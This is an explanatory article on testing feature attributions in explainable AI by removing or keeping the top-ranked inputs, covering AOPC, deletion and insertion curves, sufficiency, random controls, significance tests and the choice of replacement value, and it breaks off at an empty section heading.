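# Testing feature attributions by keeping or removing the top-ranked inputs, and the problem of choosing a neutral value

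## What feature attributions claim and why their rankings need a test

Feature attribution explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model by scoring how much each part of the input contributed to it. It belongs to explainable AI, the field that studies how people can find out why a model produced a particular output. The parts may be words, pixels, table columns or sensor readings. Sorting them by score gives a ranking, which users often care about more than the scores themselves. They take the k highest-scoring inputs, called the top-k set, to be the reasons for the prediction.

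In consumer lending, such a reading can have legal consequences. A US creditor that refuses a loan must tell the applicant the "principal reasons", and the rule's official interpretation requires those reasons to accurately describe the factors the creditor considered. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) examines a procedure that researchers at Wells Fargo proposed for cases where a model makes the decision. The procedure scores groups of related inputs by their contribution to the refusal and gives the few highest-scoring groups as the reasons. If the scores do not match what the model used, the applicant gets false reasons and may try to fix the wrong thing.

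### What goes in and what comes out

An attribution method takes a model and one input, and returns one number for each part of that input. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of these methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) write the model as a function f that turns d numbers into one number, so an attribution is a list of d numbers. For a classifier with many classes, f is the score of a single class, so the same photograph can have one attribution for "dog" and a different one for "ball".

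For text, suppose a classifier of film reviews gives "The plot is thin but the acting shines" a 0.9 probability of being positive. An attribution might score "shines" at +0.5, "but" at +0.1, "thin" at −0.2, and the other words near zero. A positive score means that the word raised the output, and a negative score means that it lowered it. The scores describe this classifier, not English, so they would be wrong if the model in fact relied on "acting" because that word was common in the favourable reviews in its training data.

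An image has far more inputs. The classifier in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) took an image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colour channels, or 150,528 numbers. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position to make a map with the same layout as the photograph. The probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square hid the dog's face. With the face hidden and the ball in view, the model's first choice became "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, the classifier was most sensitive to the wheel, although the strongest feature they found in the network's top convolutional layer was the lettering on the car.

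### The methods

Zeiler and Fergus's procedure, now called occlusion, replaces a patch of the input, runs the model again, and scores the patch by how much the output falls. It works without access to the model's internals.

The gradient method, whose output is often called a saliency map, scores pixels without replacing any of them. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) starts from the linear case, where a class score is a weighted sum of pixels and the size of each weight gives the importance of its pixel. A deep network is not linear, but a linear function approximates it close to any one image. The weights of that approximation are the derivatives of the class score with respect to the pixels. The method scores each pixel by the size of its derivative, taking the largest value across the colour channels. A high score means that a small change to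 the pixel would change the class score a lot.

That describes the effect of small changes, which can differ greatly from the effect of removing the input. Sarpong and Commey give an example with a single input, f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x) at x = 1. Setting the input to zero removes the entire output of 0.993, but the derivative at x = 1 is only 0.034 because the curve has flattened out.

*SmoothGrad* (2017) introduced the method of that name, which averages the gradient maps of several copies of the input, each with random noise added. Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the input's value, so an input whose value is zero always scores zero.

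Integrated gradients, from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), deals with the flattening by averaging derivatives along a straight line from a second input x′ to x. For each input i, it multiplies the average derivative by the change in that input, x_i − x′_i. The scores add up exactly to f(x) − f(x′). On the flattened curve above, a line from 0 to 1 gives the input a score of 0.993, the full change in the output.

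The remaining methods run the model on altered inputs, as occlusion does. LIME makes many copies of the input with random parts masked, gives more weight to the copies that resemble the original, fits a simple linear model to the outputs, and uses the coefficients as scores. RISE also masks at random, but it scores an input by the average output over the copies in which that input stayed visible. Shapley-value methods, which come from game theory, add the inputs one at a time, measure how much the output changes when input i is added, and average that change over every possible order. The exact calculation needs 2^d evaluations for d inputs, which is generally impractical beyond about 20 inputs, so practical versions such as KernelSHAP use only a sample of them.

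### Reference inputs

Integrated gradients needs the starting point x′, called the reference input here and the baseline in many papers. Occlusion, LIME, RISE and the Shapley-value methods also need one, to replace the parts of x they mask. Some Shapley-value methods average over a collection of reference inputs instead of using just one. The gradient method and SmoothGrad use none. Gradient times input has none in its formula, but it equals a one-step approximation of integrated gradients that starts from all zeros, so its implicit reference input is zero. For methods that require a choice, common reference inputs are the average of the data, a blurred copy of the image, or examples drawn from the training set. In the Wells Fargo procedure, the reference input is the profile of an approved applicant.

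The choice of reference input can change the ranking. Sarpong and Commey use the model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1) as an example. With (0, 0) as the reference input, integrated gradients scores both inputs at one half. With (1, 0), it scores the first input at 0 and the second at 1, because only the second differs between (1, 0) and (1, 1). Both sets of scores are correct for their own reference input, and the model and its prediction are the same in both cases.

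Rankings also differ between methods. Sarpong and Commey report that Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. A user who runs several methods should expect several rankings and needs a way to tell which of them, if any, fits the model.

### Why looking at the ranking does not settle it

Early work relied heavily on visual judgement. Simonyan and colleagues expected the pixels with high derivatives to coincide with the object, and they entered a 2013 object-localisation contest with a procedure built on their maps. Its error was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, which, unlike their network, had been trained for localisation. That result is good evidence that the maps carry information about where objects are, but weaker evidence about which pixels the classifier relied on most. *SmoothGrad*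 reported a gain in the "visual coherence" of maps, and a textbook, *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), describes SmoothGrad's maps as closer to human expectations. Both remarks are about how the maps look to a viewer. If a classifier recognises boats by the water around them, the correct map highlights the water, and a viewer looking for a boat will think the map is poor.

Adebayo and colleagues produced more direct evidence, which Sarpong and Commey summarise. They replaced the weights of image classifiers with random values to erase what the networks had learned, then computed the maps again. With guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that suppresses part of the backward signal, the new maps looked much like the old ones. A map that stays much the same after the model loses everything it learned gives little information about that model, however well it outlines the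 object in the image. Plain gradient maps did change. A good attribution must pass this test, but passing it is far from enough to show that an attribution is good.

An odd-looking map is also hard to interpret, because the oddity may come from the data, the network or the attribution method. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* points out this problem and responds by requiring the method to have certain formal properties. For instance, if only one input differs from the reference and this changes the output, that input must get a nonzero score. The paper claims that requiring these properties rules out artefacts of the method. That claim needs a qualification, because somebody still has to choose the reference input. The two conflicting answers for x₁x₂ both come from integrated gradients, and both have the required properties.

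A record of what the model used would settle whether an attribution is correct, but a trained network normally has no such record. Designing the data does not supply one, because the network may not use every input that was designed to be relevant. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, trained a network on synthetic images in which objects at the centre and at the edge were both relevant to the label by design. The network reached 100% accuracy on its training data while using only the objects at the edge. Grading attributions against the design would have penalised a correct attribution for leaving out the centre.

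Zhang and colleagues therefore set the weights by hand as well. One of their networks, with 17 layers and about 675,000 parameters, counts pixels of certain colours, so they know which pixels matter. The attribution methods still disagreed with one another on this network. If a method fails on such a network, that is a reason to doubt it on others, but passing is weaker evidence that it works elsewhere, because the networks people want explained learn their weights in training.

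### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two properties of an explanation that viewers are apt to confuse. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg hold that human judgement can measure only plausibility, since people who understood the model well enough to judge an explanation of it would not need the explanation.

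Jacovi and Goldberg use a thought experiment to show that even useful explanations can be unfaithful. A system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the sensible-looking highlights and distrust the others, so their decisions would improve, even though every highlight is a false account of what the model used. Jacovi and Goldberg's worst case is a judge who reads a prediction of reoffending with a convincing but unfaithful explanation and mistakes that explanation for the model's reasoning.

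The same objection applies to human annotations. *Does Faithfulness Conflict with Plausibility?* (2024) describes earlier work that collected "ground truth" explanations from crowdworkers. These annotations record which words people would rely on, and they help least when the model is wrong, which is often when someone wants an explanation. Surprising explanations are worth having if they are faithful, but unfaithful methods produce them too, so *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) goes too far in calling implausible explanations the really useful ones.

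Nobody can observe a model's "reasoning" directly, so Shanklin and colleagues define faithfulness by behaviour, as how accurately an explanation represents what the model does for a particular input. For an attribution, this means how well the scores reflect what the model actually uses, whether or not people find them plausible. Faithfulness is a matter of degree. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that any explanation simplifies the model and so must be wrong somewhere, so a strict yes-or-no standard would fail nearly every method.

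The definition does not specify how to interpret an attribution, and Shanklin and colleagues make this gap central to their argument. Someone who presents a top-k set may mean that the prediction depends on those inputs, or that those inputs are enough to support it. One of these claims can be true of a set while the other is false.

### Notation for altered inputs

Testing either claim means running the model on versions of x with some inputs replaced. Let A be the set of inputs to keep, and let r be a list of replacement values, one for each input. Then f(x_A, r) is the model's output when every input in A keeps its value from x and every other input takes its value from r. This equals f(x) when A contains all the inputs and f(r) when A is empty.

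In the film review, if A contains only "shines" and r is a blank for every word, f(x_A, r) is the model's output for seven blanks followed by "shines". In the photograph of the Pomeranian, if A contains all the pixels outside the square and r is grey, the square's occlusion score is f(x) − f(x_A, r). An experimenter can choose the test's replacement values separately from the attribution method's reference input, though in practice both are often the same black image or row of zeros.

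Under the excluding criterion, the experimenter replaces the top-k inputs with a value r and checks whether the output changes more than it does after replacing random sets of the same size. Under the retaining criterion, the experimenter keeps only the top-k inputs, replaces the rest with r, and checks whether f(x_A, r) still reproduces f(x). Both results depend on r as well as on the ranking. Ideally, r would be neutral, removing an input's information without adding any of its own. A grey square over a dog's face isn't neutral in this sense, because it hides the face but adds a square to the picture.

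## The excluding criterion: removing the top-ranked inputs and comparing with random removal

An experimenter applies the excluding criterion in five steps:

1. Compute the attribution for the input x and sort the inputs by score.
2. Replace the top-k set with the replacement values r and leave every other input alone.
3. Run the model again and record the drop, f(x) − f(x_A, r), where A contains all the inputs outside the top-k set.
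4. Do the same for many randomly chosen sets of k inputs.
5. Compare the drop from the top-k set with the drops from the random sets.

For a classifier, f remains the score of the class the model predicted for the unaltered input, even if another class scores higher after some inputs are removed.

### A worked example

The model f = 3a + 2b + c + 0d outputs 6 when all four inputs equal 1. If zero is a neutral value for each input, a correct attribution scores them 3, 2, 1 and 0, so the top two are a and b. Setting both to zero lowers the output by 5, to 1.

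Four inputs form six possible pairs:

| Pair excluded | Drop in output |
|---|---|
| a and b | 5 |
| a and c | 4 |
| a and d | 3 |
| b and c | 3 |
| b and d | 2 |
| c and d | 1 |

The average drop is 3, so the correct top-2 set beats the average pair by 2.

Without a comparison with random removal, almost any ranking would look good, because excluding even c and d, the pair with the least effect, lowers the output. Suppose a faulty attribution puts b and d at the top. Excluding them lowers the output by 2, a third of its value, but excluding a random pair lowers it by 3 on average.

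### Three ways to score the drop

The result can depend heavily on k, the number of inputs removed. Suppose one attribution ranks a first and c second, while another ranks b first and a second. The first attribution produces the larger drop at k = 1 (3 against 2), but the second does at k = 2 (5 against 4). Researchers therefore often remove the inputs in stages and combine the results.

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, divided images into squares of 9 by 9 pixels and replaced the squares with random noise one at a time, starting with the highest-ranked. If x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after k replacements, the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) is

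AOPC = 1/(L + 1) × ⟨ Σ f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾) ⟩, with the sum running from k = 0 to k = L.

L is the number of replacements, and the angle brackets stand for an average over all images in the dataset. A higher AOPC is better. In the four-input model with L = 4, the correct order gives drops of 0, 3, 5, 6 and 6, so its AOPC is 4. Random orders average 3, and the reverse of the correct order gets 2.

Samek and colleagues stopped after 100 squares, or 15.7% of the image, because they were interested only in the highly ranked regions. They tested three attribution methods on 5,040 images from each of three datasets and used a random ordering of the same squares as the control. Layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that passes the output score back through the network layer by layer, had the highest AOPC on all three datasets. The gradient method came last on SUN397, a collection of scene photographs,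 and scored below random order, which a comparison of the three methods alone would not have shown. The classifier was trained on a different collection, MIT Places, and on test images from that collection the gradient method beat random order, at least for the first squares. Samek and colleagues' explanation is that derivatives are less reliable on images unlike the training data.

In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) set the next N highest-ranked pixels to zero, ran the model, and repeated this until no pixels were left. The deletion curve plots the probability of the predicted class against the fraction of pixels removed, and the score is the area under the curve. A good ranking makes the probability fall early, so a smaller area is better. For the four-input model, the correct order gives outputs of 6, 3, 1, 0 and 0 and an area of 1.75, while the average area for random orders is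 3.

On ImageNet photographs with the ResNet50 network, RISE scored 0.108, LIME 0.122, Grad-CAM (which builds a coarse map from the network's internal layers) 0.123, and occlusion 0.142. Petsiuk and colleagues did not include a random order, so their figures rank the four methods but don't show how far any of them is from chance. If the network lost confidence after a few black pixels anywhere in the image, all four scores would be low.

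For text, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, defined comprehensiveness as the drop in the predicted class's probability after the selected words are deleted. Nothing replaces the deleted words, so the text gets shorter. A negative value means that the model became more confident without them. They selected the k highest-scoring words, where k was the average number of words that human annotators had marked as evidence in the dataset. They also used a version that averages the drop after deleting the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words. They chose percentages because their datasets range from sentence pairs of about 16 words to medical articles of nearly 5,000. Confusingly, they call this averaged version AOPC too.

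| | Removed at each step | Stopping point | Put in its place | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area over the perturbation curve | One 9 by 9 square | 100 squares (15.7% of the image) | Random noise | Average drop in the class score, over steps and images; higher is better |
| Deletion curve | N pixels | The whole image | Zero | Area under the class probability, for each image; lower is better |
| Comprehensiveness | All selected words at once, or five growing percentages | The selection, or 50% of the text | Nothing | Drop in the class probability, averaged if there are several sizes; higher is better |

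Shanklin and colleagues point out that AOPC and comprehensiveness both measure the fall in the score and differ only in which altered inputs they use. That choice alone makes the numbers incomparable between papers. Papers that use the same measure may also stop removing inputs at different points. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) mentions studies that remove only 3.6%, 30% or 50% of the pixels.

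Raw scores are not comparable between datasets either, because random rankings score higher on some datasets than on others. DeYoung and colleagues also scored random rankings of the words, averaged over ten runs. On a fact-checking dataset, random rankings had an averaged comprehensiveness of 0.034. Ranking words by attention (the weights with which the network combines its representations of the words) scored 0.037, barely better than chance, while the gradient method scored 0.059 and LIME 0.212. On a dataset of sentence pairs, attention scored 0.105 and random rankings 0.081. Attention's margin over chance there was 0.024, almost the same as the gradient method's 0.025 on the fact-checking data, although its raw score was nearly twice as high.

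All three measures are easiest to interpret when the output falls towards zero as the evidence is removed. The output of a regression model, which predicts a quantity such as the price of a house, can instead rise or fall at each step and end at any value. Hama, Mase and Owen (2022), in *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models*, therefore measure the area between the deletion curve and a straight line from f(x) to f(r). They prove that for a model that only adds up separate effects, like the four-input one, the areas for random orders average to zero, so the line can replace the random control.

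Using a straight line from the original output to the output with all inputs removed, instead of random removal, fails as a comparison when inputs interact. For f = x₁x₂ at (1, 1), with zero as the replacement value, removing either input drops the output from 1 to 0, while the line drops only to one half. Both orders fall below the line by the same amount, so even a meaningless ranking would appear to do well. Random removal is the right comparison because it falls below the line too.

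### Matching the random sets to the top-k set

The random sets must be the same size as the top-k set. In the four-input model, removing random sets of one, two and three inputs lowers the output by 1.5, 3 and 4.5 on average. Removing the worst possible set of three (b, c and d) lowers it by 3, which is less than the average for three inputs but twice the average for one. An experimenter who compared this set with random single inputs would therefore wrongly pass the ranking.

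For images, the randomly removed pixels must also be grouped like the top-ranked ones. Suppose an attribution picks out a dog's face, a connected patch of 2,500 pixels, and the control removes 2,500 pixels scattered over the whole photograph. Petsiuk and colleagues observed that a good classifier can often fill in a tiny blurred region from its surroundings. If it can do the same for isolated missing pixels, the control barely lowers the output, and removing almost any connected patch, even one of background, will lower it more. But they also warn that masking pixels independently may have adversarial effects, meaning that slight changes in pixel values cause large changes in the model's confidence. In that case, the scattered control lowers the output a great deal, and a correct ranking may fail the comparison.

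One solution is to remove the same kind of unit in both the ranked and random conditions. Samek and colleagues did this with squares. *A general approach to compute the relevance of middle-level input features* (2020) applies the idea to larger segments of an image. The procedure fills each whole segment with noise, and the plots show every curve relative to a random order of segments. The two conditions can still differ in spatial arrangement, because the highest-ranked squares may lie next to each other on one object while random squares are spread out. A closer control would move the top-k set to random positions while keeping its shape.

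Even a well-matched random set can be too easy to beat. A catalogue of evaluation measures by DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, lists edge detectors as another possible control. An edge detector marks outlines in a photograph without using the model. If a classifier relies on objects with clear outlines, an edge detector could easily beat random selection. Beating an edge detector is therefore better evidence that an attribution's ranking reflects the model than beating random selection.

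### How many random sets a claim of significance needs

A drop that beats the random average may still be luck. In the four-input model, a pair picked blindly has a one in three chance of beating the average of 3, since two of the six pairs do so. A significance test estimates how often a ranking with no information would do as well as the one under test. The experimenter draws m random sets, counts the number b whose drop is at least as large as that of the top-k set, and calculates

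p = (b + 1)/(m + 1).

Phipson and Smyth (2010) explain in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* why the formula adds one to both b and m. In genetics, their subject, many researchers used b/m instead, which is zero whenever no random draw does as well as the real result, however few draws there were. With 1,000 draws for each of 30,000 genes, they calculate that about 30 genes would get a p-value of exactly zero even if no gene had any effect. The correct formula can never go below 1/(m + 1). If some draws repeat, the exact p-value is slightly smaller than the formula gives, so the formula is conservative.

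With n random sets, the smallest possible p-value for a prediction is 1/(n + 1), so ten random sets cannot give a p-value below 1/11, or about 0.09. A claim at the 0.05 level needs at least 19 random sets, a claim at 0.01 needs 99, and a claim at 0.001 needs 999. These numbers are enough only if removing the top-k set has a larger effect than removing any of the random sets.

When a model has few inputs, even the best ranking may not be significantly better than random removal. The four-input model has only six pairs, so an experimenter can check them all. The correct pair comes first out of six, which gives p = 1/6, so no ranking of this model's inputs can reach the 0.05 level at k = 2.

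If an experimenter tests each image separately with 19 random sets, a meaningless ranking will still pass on one image in 20. That would be about 252 passes over the 5,040 images that Samek and colleagues used from each dataset. To support a general claim about an attribution method, the experimenter can instead calculate a gap for each image (the drop from the top-k set minus the average random drop) and test whether the mean gap is above zero. The number of images then matters more than the number of random sets per image. The conclusion applies to the average over images, so some individual predictions may still have bad rankings.

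### What a pass establishes

A pass means that the model's output depended more on the top-k inputs than on a typical set of the same size and grouping, given this replacement value. Part of the drop in output may come from the replacement itself, as with the grey square over the Pomeranian's face.

Passing the test at a single k doesn't show that the attribution ranks the inputs within the top k correctly. In the four-input model, the drop is 5 whether the attribution ranks a above b or b above a. A pass also doesn't show that the sizes of the scores are right, since scores of 100, 99, 1 and 0 would select the same pair as the correct 3, 2, 1 and 0. Removing the inputs in stages tests the order but not the sizes. A pass also doesn't show that a and b would be enough to support the output without c. A failure doesn't necessarily mean the attribution is wrong, because a model may use an input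 and still give the same output without it if another input carries the same information.

### A modern case: forecasting grocery sales

Kechyn (2026), in *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?*, applied the criterion to a model that forecasts sales for a grocery retailer, Corporación Favorita. The data consist of 174,685 series, each recording the daily sales of one item in one shop, over 1,688 days. The model is a convolutional network in the style of WaveNet, which was originally designed to generate audio. It predicts the next 16 days of sales from the last 90 days of sales and a record of whether the item was on promotion each day. A single network forecasts all the series.

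Kechyn drew 30 series at random and ranked each one's input positions by attributed importance. In the deletion test, he masked positions from the highest-ranked down and plotted how much the forecast changed in either direction. A good ranking should therefore make this curve rise faster than a random order does, whereas Petsiuk and colleagues' curve should fall. The mean gap between the ranked and random curves was 0.217. In the insertion test, he started with every position masked, restored them in ranked order, and measured how quickly the forecast returned to its original value. The mean gap was 0.271 in favour of the attribution. A t-test of the 30 gaps against zero gave p = 0.00003 for deletion and p = 0.003 for insertion.

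Both results are averages, and the gaps vary a lot between series, with a standard deviation of 0.24 for deletion and 0.44 for insertion. If the gaps were normally distributed, the attribution would have done worse than random order on roughly one series in five for deletion and one in four for insertion. Kechyn accepts this limit and claims faithfulness only for the population of series. A retailer who wants to know why the model forecast a large order for one item can't assume that the ranking for that item is faithful.

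It is not entirely clear which of Kechyn's two attribution methods passed the test. His main proposal restores named groups of inputs, such as the seasonal pattern, the recent trend and the promotions, in a fixed order and credits each group with the change in the forecast when it returns. These contributions add up exactly to the difference between the full forecast and the fully masked one. The second method, a gradient-based SHAP estimator, approximates Shapley values from derivatives and scores every position separately, comparing the input with a background of randomly sampled reference inputs. Kechyn presents the test result as evidence for the group method, but the ranking appears to come from the SHAP estimator, because the deletion and insertion tests need a ranking of single positions and he reports that he had to fix the random background to make their results reproducible. If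 so, the group contributions still need their own test. Their exact sum cannot replace it, because the contributions add up correctly for any order of groups, while the credit for each group changes with the order.

Kechyn also repeated the evaluation with five different random backgrounds. The deletion gap stayed between 0.216 and 0.263 (largest p-value 0.0001), and the insertion gap between 0.269 and 0.284 (largest p-value 0.004). This is good evidence that the result did not depend on one particular background. But the background is part of the attribution method, not the masking in the test, so these runs don't show whether the result would hold with other replacement values.

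Random order is also a weak baseline for sales data. The last few days before a forecast probably matter more to the model than days three months earlier. Ranking the days from latest to earliest, without using the model, might therefore beat random order too. Kechyn compared the attribution only with random order, so this simple ranking might have done just as well.

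## The retaining criterion: whether the top-ranked inputs alone reproduce the full output

Removing the top-ranked inputs leaves open whether they would be enough without the rest. To find out, an experimenter applies the retaining criterion in four steps:

1. Compute the attribution for the input x and take the top-k set, as before.
2. Keep those inputs and replace all the others with r.
3. Run the model and compare f(x_A, r), where A is now the top-k set, with the full output f(x).
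4. Do the same for random sets of k inputs, and once with no inputs kept at all.

In the four-input model 3a + 2b + c + 0d, keeping a and b gives 5 of the full output of 6, compared with an average of 3 across all pairs. Keeping a, b and c reproduces the full 6. Any ranking passes once k, the number of inputs kept, is large enough, so a pass means little unless the experimenter reports k. A pass also means little if the model gives much the same output with nothing kept, which is why that run is included. For example, if a film-review classifier gives a blank page a 0.9 probability of being positive, almost any few bland words will reproduce a prediction of 0.9.

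### Searching for the smallest set that is enough

Several versions of the criterion search for the smallest part of the input that keeps the output high, without first ranking the inputs. They use that part as the explanation.

Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, call their version the preservation game. A mask m gives each pixel a number between 0 and 1, where 1 keeps the pixel and 0 replaces it completely with an average colour, noise or blur. The best mask minimises

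λ‖m‖₁ − f_c(Φ(x; m)).

Here ‖m‖₁ is the sum of the mask's values (roughly the number of pixels kept), Φ(x; m) is the altered image, and f_c is the probability of class c. λ is the penalty for each pixel kept, so keeping one more is worthwhile only if it raises the probability by more than λ. Fong and Vedaldi also define a deletion game, which searches for the smallest region whose removal makes the probability drop sharply.

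The preservation game has a clear target, because the altered input should give the original output. *Learning Perturbations to Explain Time Series Predictions* (2023) points out that in the deletion game it is unclear how far the new output should be from the original. The paper's deletion version therefore uses the model's output on an all-zero input as its target. In an experiment comparing the two, preservation did better on every measure but one.

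Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, define the smallest sufficient region as the smallest region of an image that alone allows a confident classification. In their example, a small piece of a photograph of seals, including part of a face with whiskers, was enough for the classifier to give "seal" a confidence of over 90%. They think a person would find this piece difficult to recognise.

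They also propose a score that needs no replacement value. The experimenter cuts out the tightest rectangle that contains the whole region, stretches it to the size the classifier accepts, and calculates

s = log(max(a, 0.05)) − log(p),

where a is the rectangle's share of the image and p is the class probability for the stretched crop. Lower is better. A crop of a quarter of the image with p = 0.9 scores −1.28, while the whole image with the same probability scores 0.11. The rectangle can contain much more than the region, however. If the region consists of two patches in opposite corners, the crop is the entire image. The original output f(x) also doesn't appear in the formula, so a crop can score well with a probability far from the original one.

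Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, set a threshold τ for the decision, such as a probability of 0.7, and replace missing inputs with their average values in the data. A sufficient input subset is a minimal set of inputs that keeps the output at τ or above. They look for a collection of such subsets that meets three conditions:

- Each subset reaches τ without any other inputs.
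- No smaller part of a subset reaches τ.
- The inputs outside all the subsets don't reach τ together.

Checking every possible set would take too long, so the procedure uses backward selection. At each step, it masks the input whose removal lowers the output least, until all inputs are masked. It then restores the inputs in reverse order until the output reaches the threshold τ. The restored inputs form the first subset. The procedure then masks that subset permanently and repeats the search among the remaining inputs.

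With τ = 5, backward selection on the four-input model masks d, c, b and a in that order. Restoring a gives 3 and adding b gives 5, so the first subset is a and b. The remaining inputs together reach only 1, so the search ends. With τ = 3, a is enough alone, and b and c form a second subset with the same output. One prediction can therefore have several sufficient subsets that share no inputs, and none of them should be presented as the only reason for the prediction. If the average input already reaches τ, the procedure returns no subset, because the model would make that decision by default.

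Carter and colleagues tried backward selection on a network that predicts a beer's aroma rating from a written review. For comparison, they kept the same number of words as in their own subsets but chose them by integrated gradients or LIME, and the output often fell far short of the threshold. Backward selection was bound to have an advantage, because it searches directly for words that keep the output above the threshold. Still, the result shows that the top-ranked words from the other methods were often not sufficient.

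### Scoring an existing ranking

The insertion curve applies the criterion to a ranking at every value of k. Petsiuk and colleagues start with a heavily blurred copy of the image, restore the pixels from the highest-ranked down, and plot the class probability. A larger area under the curve indicates a better ranking. In the four-input model, starting from zeros, the correct order gives outputs of 0, 3, 5, 6 and 6 and an area of 4.25. Random orders average an area of 3, and the reverse order gives 1.75.

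Petsiuk and colleagues use a blurred canvas because a plain one can create false evidence. If the restored pixels form an oval, for example, the classifier may label the image a balloon. The blurred canvas gave higher scores for all the methods they tested, so insertion scores from different canvases aren't comparable. The starting point also has to suit the kind of data. *TimeREISE* (2022) starts a time series with every point at its mean value, and *REVEX* (2024) scores explanations of video classifiers with the same blur that produced the explanations.

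The area under an insertion curve combines all values of k, which can hide whether any useful k reproduces the output. Suppose one curve immediately jumps to 70% of the full output and stays there until the last inputs return, while another stays at zero until half the inputs are back and then jumps to 100%. The first has the larger area (0.7 against 0.5), but only the second reproduces the output from half the inputs. According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), insertion also favours spread-out attribution maps, which bring in secondary evidence early, while deletion favours sharp ones. Early insertion scores also come from nearly empty images, which are unlike the training data.

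For text, DeYoung and colleagues define sufficiency as the predicted class's probability given the full text minus its probability given the selected words alone. Lower scores are better, and zero means that the selected words alone give the original probability. They select the words and average the score over several selection sizes, as they do for comprehensiveness.

A method can beat random rankings under the excluding criterion but do worse than them on sufficiency, where lower scores are better. Attention did so on the sentence pairs, with an averaged sufficiency of 0.583 compared with 0.487 for random rankings. The gradient method scored 0.472 on the same data and LIME 0.389. On the fact-checking data, it was the gradient method that did slightly worse than random rankings, scoring 0.136 compared with 0.122.

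### Three kinds of restricted model

A restricted model is the model limited to the retained inputs. Experimenters restrict models in three ways, each of which tests something different.

| Restriction | Question it answers | Replacement value |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, other inputs replaced | Does the model give the same output when r stands in for the rest? | Needed, and ideally neutral |
| Same model, shorter input | Does the model give the same output for an input made only of the retained parts? | Not needed, but shortening can change the meaning |
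| New predictor trained on the retained inputs | Do the retained inputs carry enough information to predict the label? | Not needed |

The preservation game, sufficient input subsets and the insertion curve all replace the inputs they don't retain with r. Their results reflect the model's ordinary behaviour only to the extent that r is neutral.

Shortening the input works only with models that accept inputs of different lengths, as many text classifiers do. It avoids having to choose r, but it moves the remaining words next to each other. If the top-ranked words in "The film is not long and the acting is good" are "not" and "good", the restricted text is "not good". A drop in the positive probability would then come from a phrase the review never contained. Dabkowski and Gal's crop is the equivalent for images, and it changes the size and proportions of whatever it keeps.

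In *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020) train a new predictor instead. In their system, FRESH, an ordinary classifier reads the full text and supplies importance scores, from attention or gradients. A second component uses those scores to select a fixed share of the text. A separate classifier is then trained and run on the selected text alone. Nothing outside the selection can affect this classifier's prediction, so the selection faithfully shows which words it had available.

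On film reviews, the best version of the new predictor had an F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy) of 0.94 with 30% of the text, against 0.95 for a classifier that read all of it. On single sentences labelled by sentiment, it scored 0.81 with 20% of the words, against 0.90. These scores compare predictions with the correct labels, not with the first classifier's outputs. A new predictor could match the first classifier's accuracy while relying on words that the first one ignored. Jain and colleagues accept this and claim faithfulness only for the new predictor, noting that the importance scores need not be faithful to the classifier that supplied them. FRESH therefore builds a model that comes with explanations, and its accuracy does not test an attribution for an existing model.

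Jain and colleagues also asked people to do the new predictor's job on 100 film reviews. People judged 92% of the reviews correctly from the best continuous passages that FRESH selected, and 84% correctly from random continuous passages. Film reviews repeat their verdict so often that nearly any long passage is enough to judge them, so a retaining test on such data needs a random control as much as an excluding test does.

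### What it means to reproduce the output

For a classifier, "the same output" can mean at least three things: the same top class, the same probability for that class, or the same probabilities for all classes.

Suppose a classifier of skin photographs gives probabilities of 0.6 for a harmless mole, 0.3 for melanoma and 0.1 for a wart. With only the top-ranked pixels, it gives 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. The top class and its probability are unchanged, so the restricted output passes the first two tests. But the probability of melanoma has fallen from 0.3 to 0.1, which could change what a doctor does next.

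The Kullback–Leibler divergence detects the difference. For full probabilities p and restricted probabilities q, it is

D = Σ p_i ln(p_i / q_i),

which is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical. The first class contributes 0.6 ln 1 = 0. The other two contribute 0.3 ln 3 and 0.1 ln(1/3), or 0.33 and −0.11, so the divergence is 0.22 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms). The pixels that the attribution left out had no net effect on "mole", but they mattered for the choice between the alternatives.

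Keeping the top class is usually the easiest test to pass. A restricted output of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30 passes it, even though the three classes are now almost equally likely. An output can also pass the second test and fail the first. If the full output is 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25 and the restricted output is 0.4, 0.6 and 0, the original top class keeps its probability but no longer ranks first. This cannot happen when its original probability is above one half. With only two classes, the second and third tests are equivalent, because one probability determines the other.

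Which output to compare depends on what the user claims the attribution explains. An explanation of why a model chose one class over the rest may need only the top class. An explanation of the model's confidence needs the probability, and one that also covers which alternatives the model rated as likely needs the full distribution. Models that aren't classifiers need other measures. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2020) replaces the class probability with a similarity score between the original detection and the model's output for the partly hidden image.

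### When the restricted output is higher than the full output

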